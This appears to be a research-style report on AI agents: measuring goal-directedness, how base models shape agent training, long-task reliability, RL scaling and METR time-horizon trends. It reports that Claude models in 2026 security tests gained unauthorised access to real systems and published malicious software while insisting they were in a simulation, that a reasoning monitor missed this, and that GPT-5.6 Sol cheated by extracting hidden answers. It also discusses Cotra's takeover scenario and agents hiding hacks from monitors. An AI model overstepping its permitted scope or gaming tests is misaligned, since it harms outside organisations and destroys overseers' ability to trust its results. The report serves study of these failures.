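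Turner questions whether training an agent on reward leads it to plan for reward. If training first strengthens ordinary task-related computations, Alex, the agent in Cotra's scenario, may have no reason to search for the judges' mistakes, and may avoid changes that would make it care less about its tasks. Cotra also simplifies by having the company train Alex from scratch in one enormous run, whereas current agents start from models of human text, which include honest and conscientious characters. Training may therefore have better traits to strengthen, but the same text also contains deceptive characters.

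Whether an agent learns a hack also depends on exploration. Training can't reinforce a deception that the agent never tries, so an agent may finish training without discovering a hack that would have increased its reward. Developers also compare models on checks outside the reward and can reject one that cheats. This selects against agents that exploit errors openly, but it may favour an agent that can recognise the checks and behave well on them.

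The evidence so far supports some of the steps in Cotra's scenario. Agents exploit faulty scores, and training against a monitor can teach them to hide it. Neither result shows that an agent has a lasting goal for which it wants power. The scenario also concerns a model able to defeat humanity, so the absence of such a goal in present systems is only limited reassurance.

### Measuring goal-directedness

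Before asking which goal an agent pursues, researchers can measure how fully it pursues the one in its prompt. A low score alone doesn't show this, because the agent may lack the necessary skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare an agent's result with what it could achieve by making full use of its abilities:

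GD = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

A score of 1 means the agent fully uses its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. Suppose an agent has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices would average 15 cm, the agent's abilities would allow 17 cm, and it averages 16.4 cm. Its score is (16.4 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.7. An unskilled agent can still score 1 if it does as well as its skills allow.

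Everitt and colleagues estimate those abilities by testing the parts of a task separately. In the tower task, each measurement of a block has a random error of about 10%, and averaging nine measurements cuts this to about 3%. They first ask a model only to estimate a block's height, and record its errors. They then run a simulation with the same errors to calculate how tall a tower the model should be able to build. In other tasks, the model must build two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with random disturbances and irrelevant text.

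In tests of eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when the measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure again, but built a poor tower without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat but did not eliminate the shortfall.

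Models kept roughly the same order across the four tasks, which suggests that the score measures a fairly general trait. However, all four tasks involve stacking blocks. Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models because these often invented the environment's replies, so the results are weak evidence about current agents. They also did not compare models before and after reinforcement learning, but a developer could do so with the same test to see whether training made the agent use more of its existing ability.

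Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined a model's internals as well as its behaviour in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, navigate grids to a goal square and compared its moves with the best possible ones. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference to its performance, so the agent was responding to the task rather than to a familiar layout.

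Adding a useless key changed the agent's behavior. When a grid had no door to unlock, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and the key lay on one of them, the agent picked it up 67.3% of the time. This resembles a misgeneralized goal, but the prompt had explained what keys do, and the agent may have taken that as a hint. The experiment doesn't show that reward training caused the attraction to the key.

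Arghal and colleagues then trained probes, small models trained to extract information from the agent's internal activations. The probes recovered a rough map of where the agent and the goal were, and plans several moves long. After the agent had reasoned in words, the activations held less information about the map and more about the next move. The agent's actions were broadly consistent with the recovered maps, so some moves that looked wrong on the real grid may have made sense on the agent's inaccurate one, which a test of behaviour alone could not detect.

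An agent can also pursue its instructions too single-mindedly. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tests computer-use agents for this "blind goal-directedness". A judging model reviews the agent's reasoning and actions, and scores separately whether the agent showed an undesired intention and whether it carried that intention out. With separate scores, an agent doesn't count as safe just because it lacked the skill to do harm.

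### Recklessness in the 2026 incidents

Real cases of this kind came to light in 2026, when Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and published a fuller study, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In each test, the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

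The seven runs involved four models and each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic found that the models recklessly kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm, and that their reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation.

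In July, Anthropic largely accepted the models' written explanations, but it later tested them by restarting Mythos 5 partway through the transcript and editing the evidence. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same tool results without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise that a system was real.

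Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It was much less likely to continue when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped once it realised that the systems were real, but it continued in most reruns.

Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. This counts against reading the incidents as examples of Cotra's scenario. Persistent habits from training, a search for reward, or a mistaken goal of completing the exercise regardless of the consequences could each explain them. Anthropic was assessing its own models, but it has given METR wide access to the transcripts for an independent investigation.

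The configuration error can't be the whole explanation either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there too.

The search for a cause in training was inconclusive. Anthropic found biased reasoning in reinforcement learning transcripts, but it did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the environments did not directly reward it. Adding more environments designed to teach good conduct reduced the biased reasoning on a held-out test. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

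The new monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But a monitor that reviewed the agent's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed the problem. None had combined mixed signals about whether the setting was real with a security exercise that could not be solved within its permitted scope. Anthropic has since added such tests.

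## How a better base model changes the agent built on it

The newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's simulation, but this doesn't show whether the base model or the later training helped, because successive models usually differ in both. A stronger base model can improve an agent by giving reinforcement learning more successful attempts to reward, making fewer errors per step, recovering from more of its errors, and making better use of the same scaffold.

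### More successes to learn from

A better base model produces more groups of attempts that contain both successes and failures, which give reinforcement learning something to learn from. Across pretraining checkpoints, Bansal and colleagues found that a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally went with a higher pass@k afterwards. Even very rare successes can be enough for a model to improve. When Qu trained three small models with identical reinforcement learning, a Gemma model improved and two Qwen models did not. Before training, the Gemma model had solved only 6 of 2,000 training prompts, with 64 attempts at each, and none of the held-out problems.

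*PRISM* (2026) applied the same reinforcement learning to four base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with and without mid-training. Without mid-training, the final mathematics scores were about 37 points lower, and two of the models stayed near zero on the hardest problems throughout.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations can partly make up for a weak base model. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), Qwen3-8B solved 5.3% of a set of software repair tasks in the chosen scaffold before further training. It solved 1.0% after reinforcement learning alone, but 35.7% after a modest amount of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

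### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose an agent has to complete n steps without an error, and each step succeeds independently with probability p. The whole task then succeeds with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s gives the longest task that the agent can finish at that rate:

n = ln s / ln p

| Success per step | Steps finished half the time | Steps finished 80% of the time |
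|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |

When errors are rare, the number of steps n that an agent can complete with a success rate of s = 50% is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles n. Improving per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% would add only two or three correct answers on a test of 500 single steps, which most people would take for noise. But it raises the success rate on a 69-step task from 50% to 71%. It makes little difference on a five-step task, which the agent already finishes 95% of the time, or on a 1,000-step task, which it still almost never finishes.

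Toby Ord applied the same model to METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), measuring task length in human working time instead of steps. The model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, whatever its error rate.

The formula assumes that any error ruins the attempt. If the agent notices and repairs a share r of its errors, the chance that a step ruins the attempt falls to (1 − p)(1 − r). With p = 99% and r = 80%, that chance is 0.2%, and the agent finishes 346 steps half the time, compared with 69 without repairs. If a better base model then halves the errors and raises r to 90%, the agent finishes about 1,386 steps half the time, four times as many, because each improvement doubles the length. However, repairs take extra steps, which can also go wrong.

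Errors may also cluster in certain tasks. Suppose the agent succeeds at 99.9% of steps in half its tasks and at 98.1% in the other half, for an average of 99%. It would finish about half of its 115-step tasks and about 25% of its 693-step tasks. If it succeeded at 99% of steps in every task, it would finish only 0.1% of the 693-step tasks. A better base model may therefore help most by making the agent more reliable on difficult tasks, even if its performance on easy ones hardly changes.

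Clustering of mistakes within an attempt has a different effect. If one mistake makes the next more likely, recovery becomes much harder on tasks that allow it, but this does no further harm on tasks where a single mistake already means failure.

Clusters also make error rates hard to infer from overall results. In the example with two kinds of task, the average error rate per step among attempts still free of errors falls from 1% at the start to 0.35% after 100 steps. It falls because most attempts at the difficult tasks have failed by then, not because any task has become easier. According to Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ord later concluded that agents' error rates fall as a task goes on. Zhao proves that the usual curves of success against task length can't establish this, since they are also compatible with an error rate that rises within every task.

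### Whether reliability lasts

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tests how long models can keep performing a task correctly when every step is easy. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. On each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −30, the total should go from 0 to 12, then to −18. Since the prompt supplies both the plan and the knowledge, failures show that the model can't carry out the plan reliably.

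The comparison covered Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, all answering without reasoning first. All but the smallest in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the larger models stayed accurate for many more turns. The benefit of size did not appear to shrink, though three or four sizes per family are too few to establish a law. The released models had also been post-trained, so some of the benefit may have come from that training.

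Even Qwen3-32B fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far, so its accuracy must have dropped after its nearly perfect start. To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. With a perfect record, accuracy at turn 100 was still somewhat below its initial level, which they attribute to the length of the text. Accuracy fell further as they added errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to predict likely text tends to continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

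Size helped with only one of these problems. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record of their earlier answers was correct, but still got worse when it contained errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. This could be because reinforcement learning had weakened their tendency to continue the text, or because the software removed earlier reasoning from the record. If the first explanation is right, a larger base model and reinforcement learning fix different causes of failure.

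*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) followed up by giving Qwen3-8B a 400-step bookkeeping task, also without reasoning. The model had to count records, add two numbers and flag any record it had seen before. In 8,000 steps it never miscounted. Its error rate at recognising repeats rose from 0.2% to 1.1% per step after step 200, partly because the later repeats were further from the originals. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer of these errors.

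The model's perfect counting was fragile. Irrelevant text before each record made it lose count in all 20 runs. When Serval instead changed one count by 10, the model carried the error forward every time, but a reminder of the correct count before each message corrected it within two steps. A scaffold that tracks such values can therefore provide some of the reliability the model lacks.

To test whether a step gets harder simply because the task is longer, Zhao gave two open reasoning models the same problems in a short version and a version with twice as many steps. In all four experiments, the models were less accurate in the longer version on the steps that both versions shared. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to be the largest cause. Error rates measured on short tasks can therefore make long tasks look easier than they are.

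*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring this gap directly by comparing an agent's success rate on the whole task with the rate predicted from its separate stages. If three stages each succeed 90% of the time, the predicted rate is 73%. If the agent finishes the whole task only 55% of the time, the logarithm of the ratio of predicted to actual success is 0.28, and failures compounding across the stages can't explain the difference.

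Current models still do worse as tasks get longer. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing programs that simulate 3D worlds. At 13 steps, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code scored roughly a fifth of what they scored on short tasks. Astra's score fell least when it ran in Codex, so the scaffold affected how well the same model handled longer tasks.

### Reward training across model sizes

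Most of these comparisons take finished models as they are. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, instead applied GRPO with the same settings to Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained 63 models on more than 50,000 mathematics problems and described the results with

log L = −k(N) log C + E(N), where k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

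Here L is the share of held-out problems the model gets wrong, C is the compute spent on reward training, N is the number of parameters, and E(N) sets the starting level. The learning efficiency k determines how quickly errors fall. For example, ten times the compute removes 21% of the errors when k = 0.1 and 37% when k = 0.2.

Larger models learned more efficiently, but the advantage levelled off. According to the formula, a model of size N₀ has half the maximum efficiency, one three times as large has 75%, and one nine times as large has 90%. In the experiments, the gain from size shrank noticeably beyond 32 billion parameters. At equal compute, the 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of the 72-billion-parameter one early on, because its updates each took less compute, so it could make more of them. A developer with little compute may therefore do better with the smaller model. The levelling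 off applies to the rate of learning, and the largest model still ended with the best score.

The formula also fitted Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The 70-billion Llama scored about 50% on the held-out problems, compared with about 59% for the 72-billion Qwen. Because the two models are almost the same size, differences in the content of their pretraining or earlier post-training must account for much of the gap.

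Tan and colleagues studied only mathematics problems with a single final answer. Training on them barely improved programming and made the larger models worse at logic puzzles. There is less evidence for agents. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) trained models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters to plan trips with tools. The larger models learned faster and reached higher success rates, though the size of this advantage depended on the reward. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to write programs with machine-checked proofs, and their method produced gains at every size from 1.7 to 35 billion parameters. Morris and colleagues found with TinyLoRA that larger models also need smaller updates.

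### One recipe on successive base models

Orchard, a training framework from Microsoft Research and two universities, offers a comparison between generations. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Orchard*, trained software agents from two similar-sized models in successive Qwen series and tested them on SWE-bench Verified:

| Starting model | Before Orchard's training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
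|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 22.0% | 64.3% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion parameters | 61.4% | – | 69.7% |

The newer model led the older one by 39 points before further training and by 2 points after it. Most of the initial lead therefore came from abilities that the older model could also learn through further training.

The two agents' training and testing differed, however. The older model's initial score was measured with a different scaffold, and the model needed an imitation stage before reinforcement learning. The 107,000 attempts it imitated came from two stronger models, including a much larger Qwen3.5, so the older agent learned partly from the newer generation. The newer agent also earned rewards for checking its work carefully. Qwen3.5 had probably received more agent training from its own developer, and the 61.4% would include the effect of that training.

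Nvidia ran a more controlled test. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, took one base model with 30 billion parameters, gave copies of it different mid-training, and then fine-tuned all of them identically:

| Mid-training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 55.9% | 22.9% |
| 100 billion tokens without agent attempts | 60.5% | 57.1% | 18.5% |
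| 100 billion tokens with agent attempts | 63.5% | 59.6% | 25.1% |

Recorded agent attempts made up only 10% to 15% of the mid-training text but produced most of the gain. Nvidia could isolate their effect because it controlled the data. Someone comparing two downloaded base models usually can't, and may attribute an improvement to general progress in pretraining when it came from agent data mixed into the pretraining.

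A longer run of 500 billion tokens, starting from a long-context version of the model, raised the Verified score from 60.7% to 64.5%. The chance of solving a task within several attempts also rose on all four benchmarks. That should give later reinforcement learning more successful attempts to learn from, although these scores were measured before any such training. The mid-trained models also did better in every scaffold tested. A model trained on more than ten scaffolds, as this one was, is less likely to have trouble with an unfamiliar tool format.

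Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes an experiment run before Composer 2 was built. Cursor trained three versions of a smaller Qwen model with different amounts of further pretraining on code, then gave each the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The versions with lower loss on code earned higher rewards. Nvidia, by contrast, found that loss and similar measures on the base model did not reliably predict results after fine-tuning. Loss may predict later performance well when only the amount of training varies, but poorly when the data vary too.

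The scaffold also complicates these comparisons. In Cursor's scaffold, Composer 2 solved 73.7% of SWE-bench Multilingual, and its base model, Kimi K2.5, solved 65.1%. But Moonshot had reported 73.0% for Kimi K2.5 in a different set-up, so much of the gain on this benchmark may come from adapting to Cursor's tools. The gain was much larger on Cursor's own benchmark, from 36.0% to 61.3%.

Newer base models may also have seen the answers to benchmark tasks during training. According to the Composer report, OpenAI found that frontier models could reproduce SWE-bench Verified's reference repairs from memory. A cleaner comparison would train the older and newer base models on the same demonstrations and rewards, then test them on tasks created after both models. It would also include a version of the newer model pretrained without agent data, which only its developer could make.

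### When the stronger starting point loses

Nvidia mid-trained one model on natural software data, without agent attempts. The model got better at tracking changes to files and connecting code across them, but after fine-tuning it did worse on Terminal-Bench than the model with no mid-training. Singhal and colleagues warn that the benchmark is noisy, but the share of tasks solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 44.9% to 34.8%, so chance may not fully explain the drop.

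*Singularity-Bench* (2026) found larger losses when AI agents chose the mid-training data for a base model, which then went through a fixed reinforcement learning stage. The unmodified base model scored 0.095 after that stage. Training on the data Claude Opus 5.5 chose raised that score to 0.319. Training on the data three other agents chose made the model a worse starting point for an agent, lowering the score to between 0.039 and 0.051.

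A higher score just before reinforcement learning doesn't always lead to a higher score after it. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that adding fine-tuning examples substantially improved Qwen3 models, but their scores after reinforcement learning stayed the same. Fine-tuning on short, simple examples also raised scores quickly, but the models then gained less from reinforcement learning. These were reasoning models, so agents may respond differently.

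A small model can outperform a much larger one if only the small model gets the right training. *Orchard* describes a browser agent with 4 billion parameters, trained on about 400 demonstrations and 2,200 tasks. It averaged 68.4% across three web benchmarks, substantially outperforming the 235-billion-parameter model that served as its teacher. The reward was based on the agent's own attempts, so the teacher's ability did not limit what the agent could learn.

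In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning beat prompted frontier models of the time on 8 of 12 machine-learning tasks. However, its scores were the best of 128 attempts after training had converged, while the larger models worked through a scaffold for 24 or 100 hours with their weights unchanged. The result shows that training can matter more than size on a narrow set of tasks, but not that the small model would still win if the larger ones had the same training.

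## What this means for the speed of AI progress

If reinforcement learning can make a 3-billion-parameter model outperform prompted frontier models on some tasks, the frontier models probably also have abilities that better agent training would bring out. The speed of AI progress depends partly on how much unused ability models have and how quickly developers can bring it out.

### The overhang argument

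Pretraining a frontier model is slow and expensive, but turning it into an agent has often taken a small fraction of the compute used for pretraining. Developers can reuse the same scaffold, tasks and verifiers with a new base model, at least until the tasks become too easy for it. They can therefore train each new model as an agent soon after pretraining ends, so agents improve about as fast as base models.

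If developers neglect agent training, base models still improve, and their unused ability builds up as an overhang. Suppose base models improve enough every seven months to double the length of task a trained agent could handle, but nobody trains agents for 28 months. The first developer to resume agent training would increase that length sixteenfold in one step.

Paul Christiano used this argument in 2023, when asking whether it was harmful to publish research on what agents can do. Companies were investing billions of dollars in larger models. If they invested only millions in agents, Christiano reasoned, a little more money could later produce a large and sudden improvement. Working on agents early would leave fewer easy improvements for later.

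Christiano guessed that agent work that speeds up AI by one day now would give back about half a day later, and was sympathetic to values from 0 to 0.9. A later day is also worth more, because researchers can then study dangerous behaviour directly and governments respond mainly to what AI can already do. Christiano guessed that it is worth about twice as much as a day now. If r is the share of a day given back and v is the relative value of a later day, the net effect of speeding up by one day is

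rv − 1

measured in present days. With r = 0.5 and v = 2, this is zero. With r = 0 it is a loss of one day, and with r = 0.9 a gain of 0.8. The argument therefore doesn't establish that faster agent work is good, only that its cost may be much smaller than it looks.

Some people had argued instead that early success builds momentum and speeds up later work too. Christiano thought diminishing returns would outweigh this momentum, but accepted that better agents would attract investment to AI in general and leave less time to prepare. One reply to Christiano pointed out that the answer also depends on what others would have done. Testing a dangerous kind of agent does little harm if someone is about to build it anyway, but building one that nobody else would have tried makes it arrive sooner.

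The value of r must also have fallen since 2023. Christiano noted that r averages zero across all kinds of AI progress, because speeding up everything by a day brings every result forward by a day. It is highest for neglected work and can be negative where investment is already heavy. Agents are no longer neglected, since one company has discussed spending over $1 billion a year on environments.

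Estimates of the remaining overhang are mostly guesswork. In an online discussion after GPT-5 appeared in 2025, one participant thought the overhang had shrunk or stayed level since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning had brought out the abilities that were easy to reach. They guessed that using far more compute on each task could still produce results 6 to 12 months early, at a price few users would pay. Another participant replied that even an hour of learning to write better prompts still brought large gains.

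### Post-training gains as equivalent compute

To compare agent work with pretraining, one needs a common unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed the compute-equivalent gain. Take a model trained with compute C, add an improvement such as a web browser, and measure the new score. Then estimate the compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to get the same score. The gain is

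CEG = C′ / C

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" relies on published results rather than new experiments, so many of its figures are lower limits. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that could use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on some benchmarks. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so on those benchmarks the tools improved performance by as much as at least a 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

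| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, which uses a browser | Over 13 on answering questions | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| A verifier that picks among 100 solutions | Over 26 on mathematics | About 0.05% | 200 times |
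| LATS, an agent scaffold | Over 10 on programming | None | About 80 times |
| InstructGPT, trained with demonstrations and RLHF | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | About 0.31% | Unchanged |

Most of the gains studied were equivalent to using more than 5 times the training compute, and fine-tuning typically cost under 1% as much as the original training. These gains need careful interpretation because they may be narrow. In the InstructGPT row, RLHF improved mainly one thing, whereas pretraining with 3,900 times the compute would have improved nearly everything. One also can't multiply the gains from several improvements, since they may overlap.

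The gain can also depend on the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore expresses it as a function f(C) instead of a single number. The new method needs only C/f(C) compute to match the old method at compute C. If f rises with C, tests on small models understate the gain at the frontier.

These gains can be expressed as the time that growth in training compute would take to match them. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), cites Epoch AI's estimate that the compute used for frontier training runs grew 4.5 times a year. At that rate, a fivefold gain equals about 13 months of growth and a 20-fold gain about two years, on the benchmark in question. Epoch AI also found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given pretraining loss by a factor of three each year. Greenblatt guessed that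 for useful work such as programming, all algorithmic advances together, including reinforcement learning, were equivalent to multiplying compute by more like 4.5 each year.

Agent training now costs more than it did in Davidson and colleagues' survey. If a developer spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, total compute doubles, so a fivefold gain becomes a net gain of only 2.5 times. Cursor already spends more on post-training than it cost to pretrain its base model. At that level of spending, cheap unused gains are harder to find.

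### Reasons to expect slower progress

The compute used for reinforcement learning grew quickly in 2024 and 2025 partly because it started small. Suppose it makes up 4% of a developer's training compute and grows tenfold a year, while the total grows 3.5-fold a year, Greenblatt's guess for the following years. Reinforcement learning would then use all the training compute after about three years, or in just under a year if it grew tenfold every six months. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total, and each further tenfold increase would take about 22 months.

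Greenblatt estimated in May 2025 that the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's o3 had used about as much compute as GPT-4's pretraining, and that companies could use about 30 times more. Greenblatt expected each of at least the next two or three tenfold increases to improve performance on software tasks by a similar amount. If that is right, agents would keep improving after companies reached the 30-fold limit, but more slowly unless algorithms improved faster. Epoch AI's reply to Ord argues that methods have probably become much more efficient since o3, which gives some reason to expect faster algorithmic improvement.

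Growth in total compute may slow too. Greenblatt expected this around 2029, because investment and chip manufacturing capacity are limited. AI chips already took perhaps 15% of factory capacity, which leaves room for fewer than three doublings before the industry needs new factories. AI progress might slow two or three years after compute growth does.

Greenblatt thinks that in 2025 a shortage of useful environments held back reinforcement learning more than a shortage of compute did. A better algorithm makes every unit of compute more productive, but experts who write tasks by hand add only those tasks, so growth in the number of tasks depends on hiring. If models can write most of the tasks, as they did for DeepSeek-V3.2, hiring limits that growth much less.

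Longer tasks also take longer to learn from. Suppose an agent needs 10 hours for a task that takes a person 40. A synchronous run of 300 updates would last about 125 days. If the trainer may run eight updates ahead of the generators, as in Khatri and colleagues' best runs, it can make an update every 75 minutes and finish in about 16 days. However, this requires many more attempts in progress at once. Each doubling of task length doubles these times.

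The last reason is that skills may not transfer to tasks outside training. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel posed a dilemma for people who expected human-level AI soon and also welcomed the growth of reinforcement learning. He argued that there is little point in training models in advance to use Excel or a browser if they will soon learn on the job as people do, and that human-level AI is not close if they won't. But training on many tasks may eventually produce a model that learns new ones quickly, in which case the training would not be wasted.

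In recent tests, models did clearly better on work that a program can check than on work that requires judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's time-horizon measurements and added more open-ended tasks. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

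These results show a gap in ability between the two kinds of work, but agents could be improving quickly at both. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that other domains have shown exponential trends similar to the one in software, though from very different starting points. An agent that is far behind on judgment could still be improving at the same rate.

### The record of time horizons

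METR's time horizon is the best test of these arguments because it covers several years and many developers. METR times skilled people on each task, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can handle, not how long the agent runs.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
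|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

The first four rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The others come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which lists the values in METR's data file after a March 2026 correction, so small differences between the two groups mean little.

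In its January report, METR found that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024, or about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold growth a year. The acceleration is real, but its size is uncertain, partly because it depends on which tasks are used. With METR's older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, or about 10-fold growth a year.

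The faster period roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, although METR starts it at the beginning of 2024, more than eight months before o1 was released. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. On METR's newer tasks, GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a time horizon of about 5 minutes. The horizon rose to 119 minutes with o3 and 214 minutes with GPT-5, a gain of more than fortyfold in 15 months.

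If SemiAnalysis is right, nearly all of that came from what OpenAI did after pretraining. Greenblatt thought o3 probably started from the newer GPT-4.1, but considered that model only slightly better than GPT-4o. Either way, the base model had a lot of ability that the first agents built on it did not use, as the overhang argument predicts. However, the gain came over a series of models, and OpenAI used ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1, so bringing out much of this ability took a lot of compute.

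Time horizons became harder to measure in 2026. METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable on its older tasks, and the 95% interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Metavert gives three possible horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol: about 11 hours if cheating attempts count as failures, 71 if METR excludes them, and over 270 if they count as successes. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

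Kinniment and colleagues' November update added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon still doubles about every 3.6 months. This is roughly tenfold growth a year, well above the trend before reasoning models. These measurements don't show the slowdown that some people expected once reinforcement learning took a large share of compute. It may come later, since that share may not be large yet, and frontier developers don't publish it.

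### How the forecasts did

Most forecasters expected less progress than this. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own. Superforecasters (people with strong records in geopolitical forecasting) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months.

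| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

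Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell about halfway between that trend and the old one. The faster trend continued. The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

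The first three rows measure performance on tasks whose answers a program can check, where reinforcement learning works best. But Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on total output or employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right. A forecaster who corrects for past errors should therefore expect faster progress on checkable tasks, but has less reason to expect larger effects on the whole economy.

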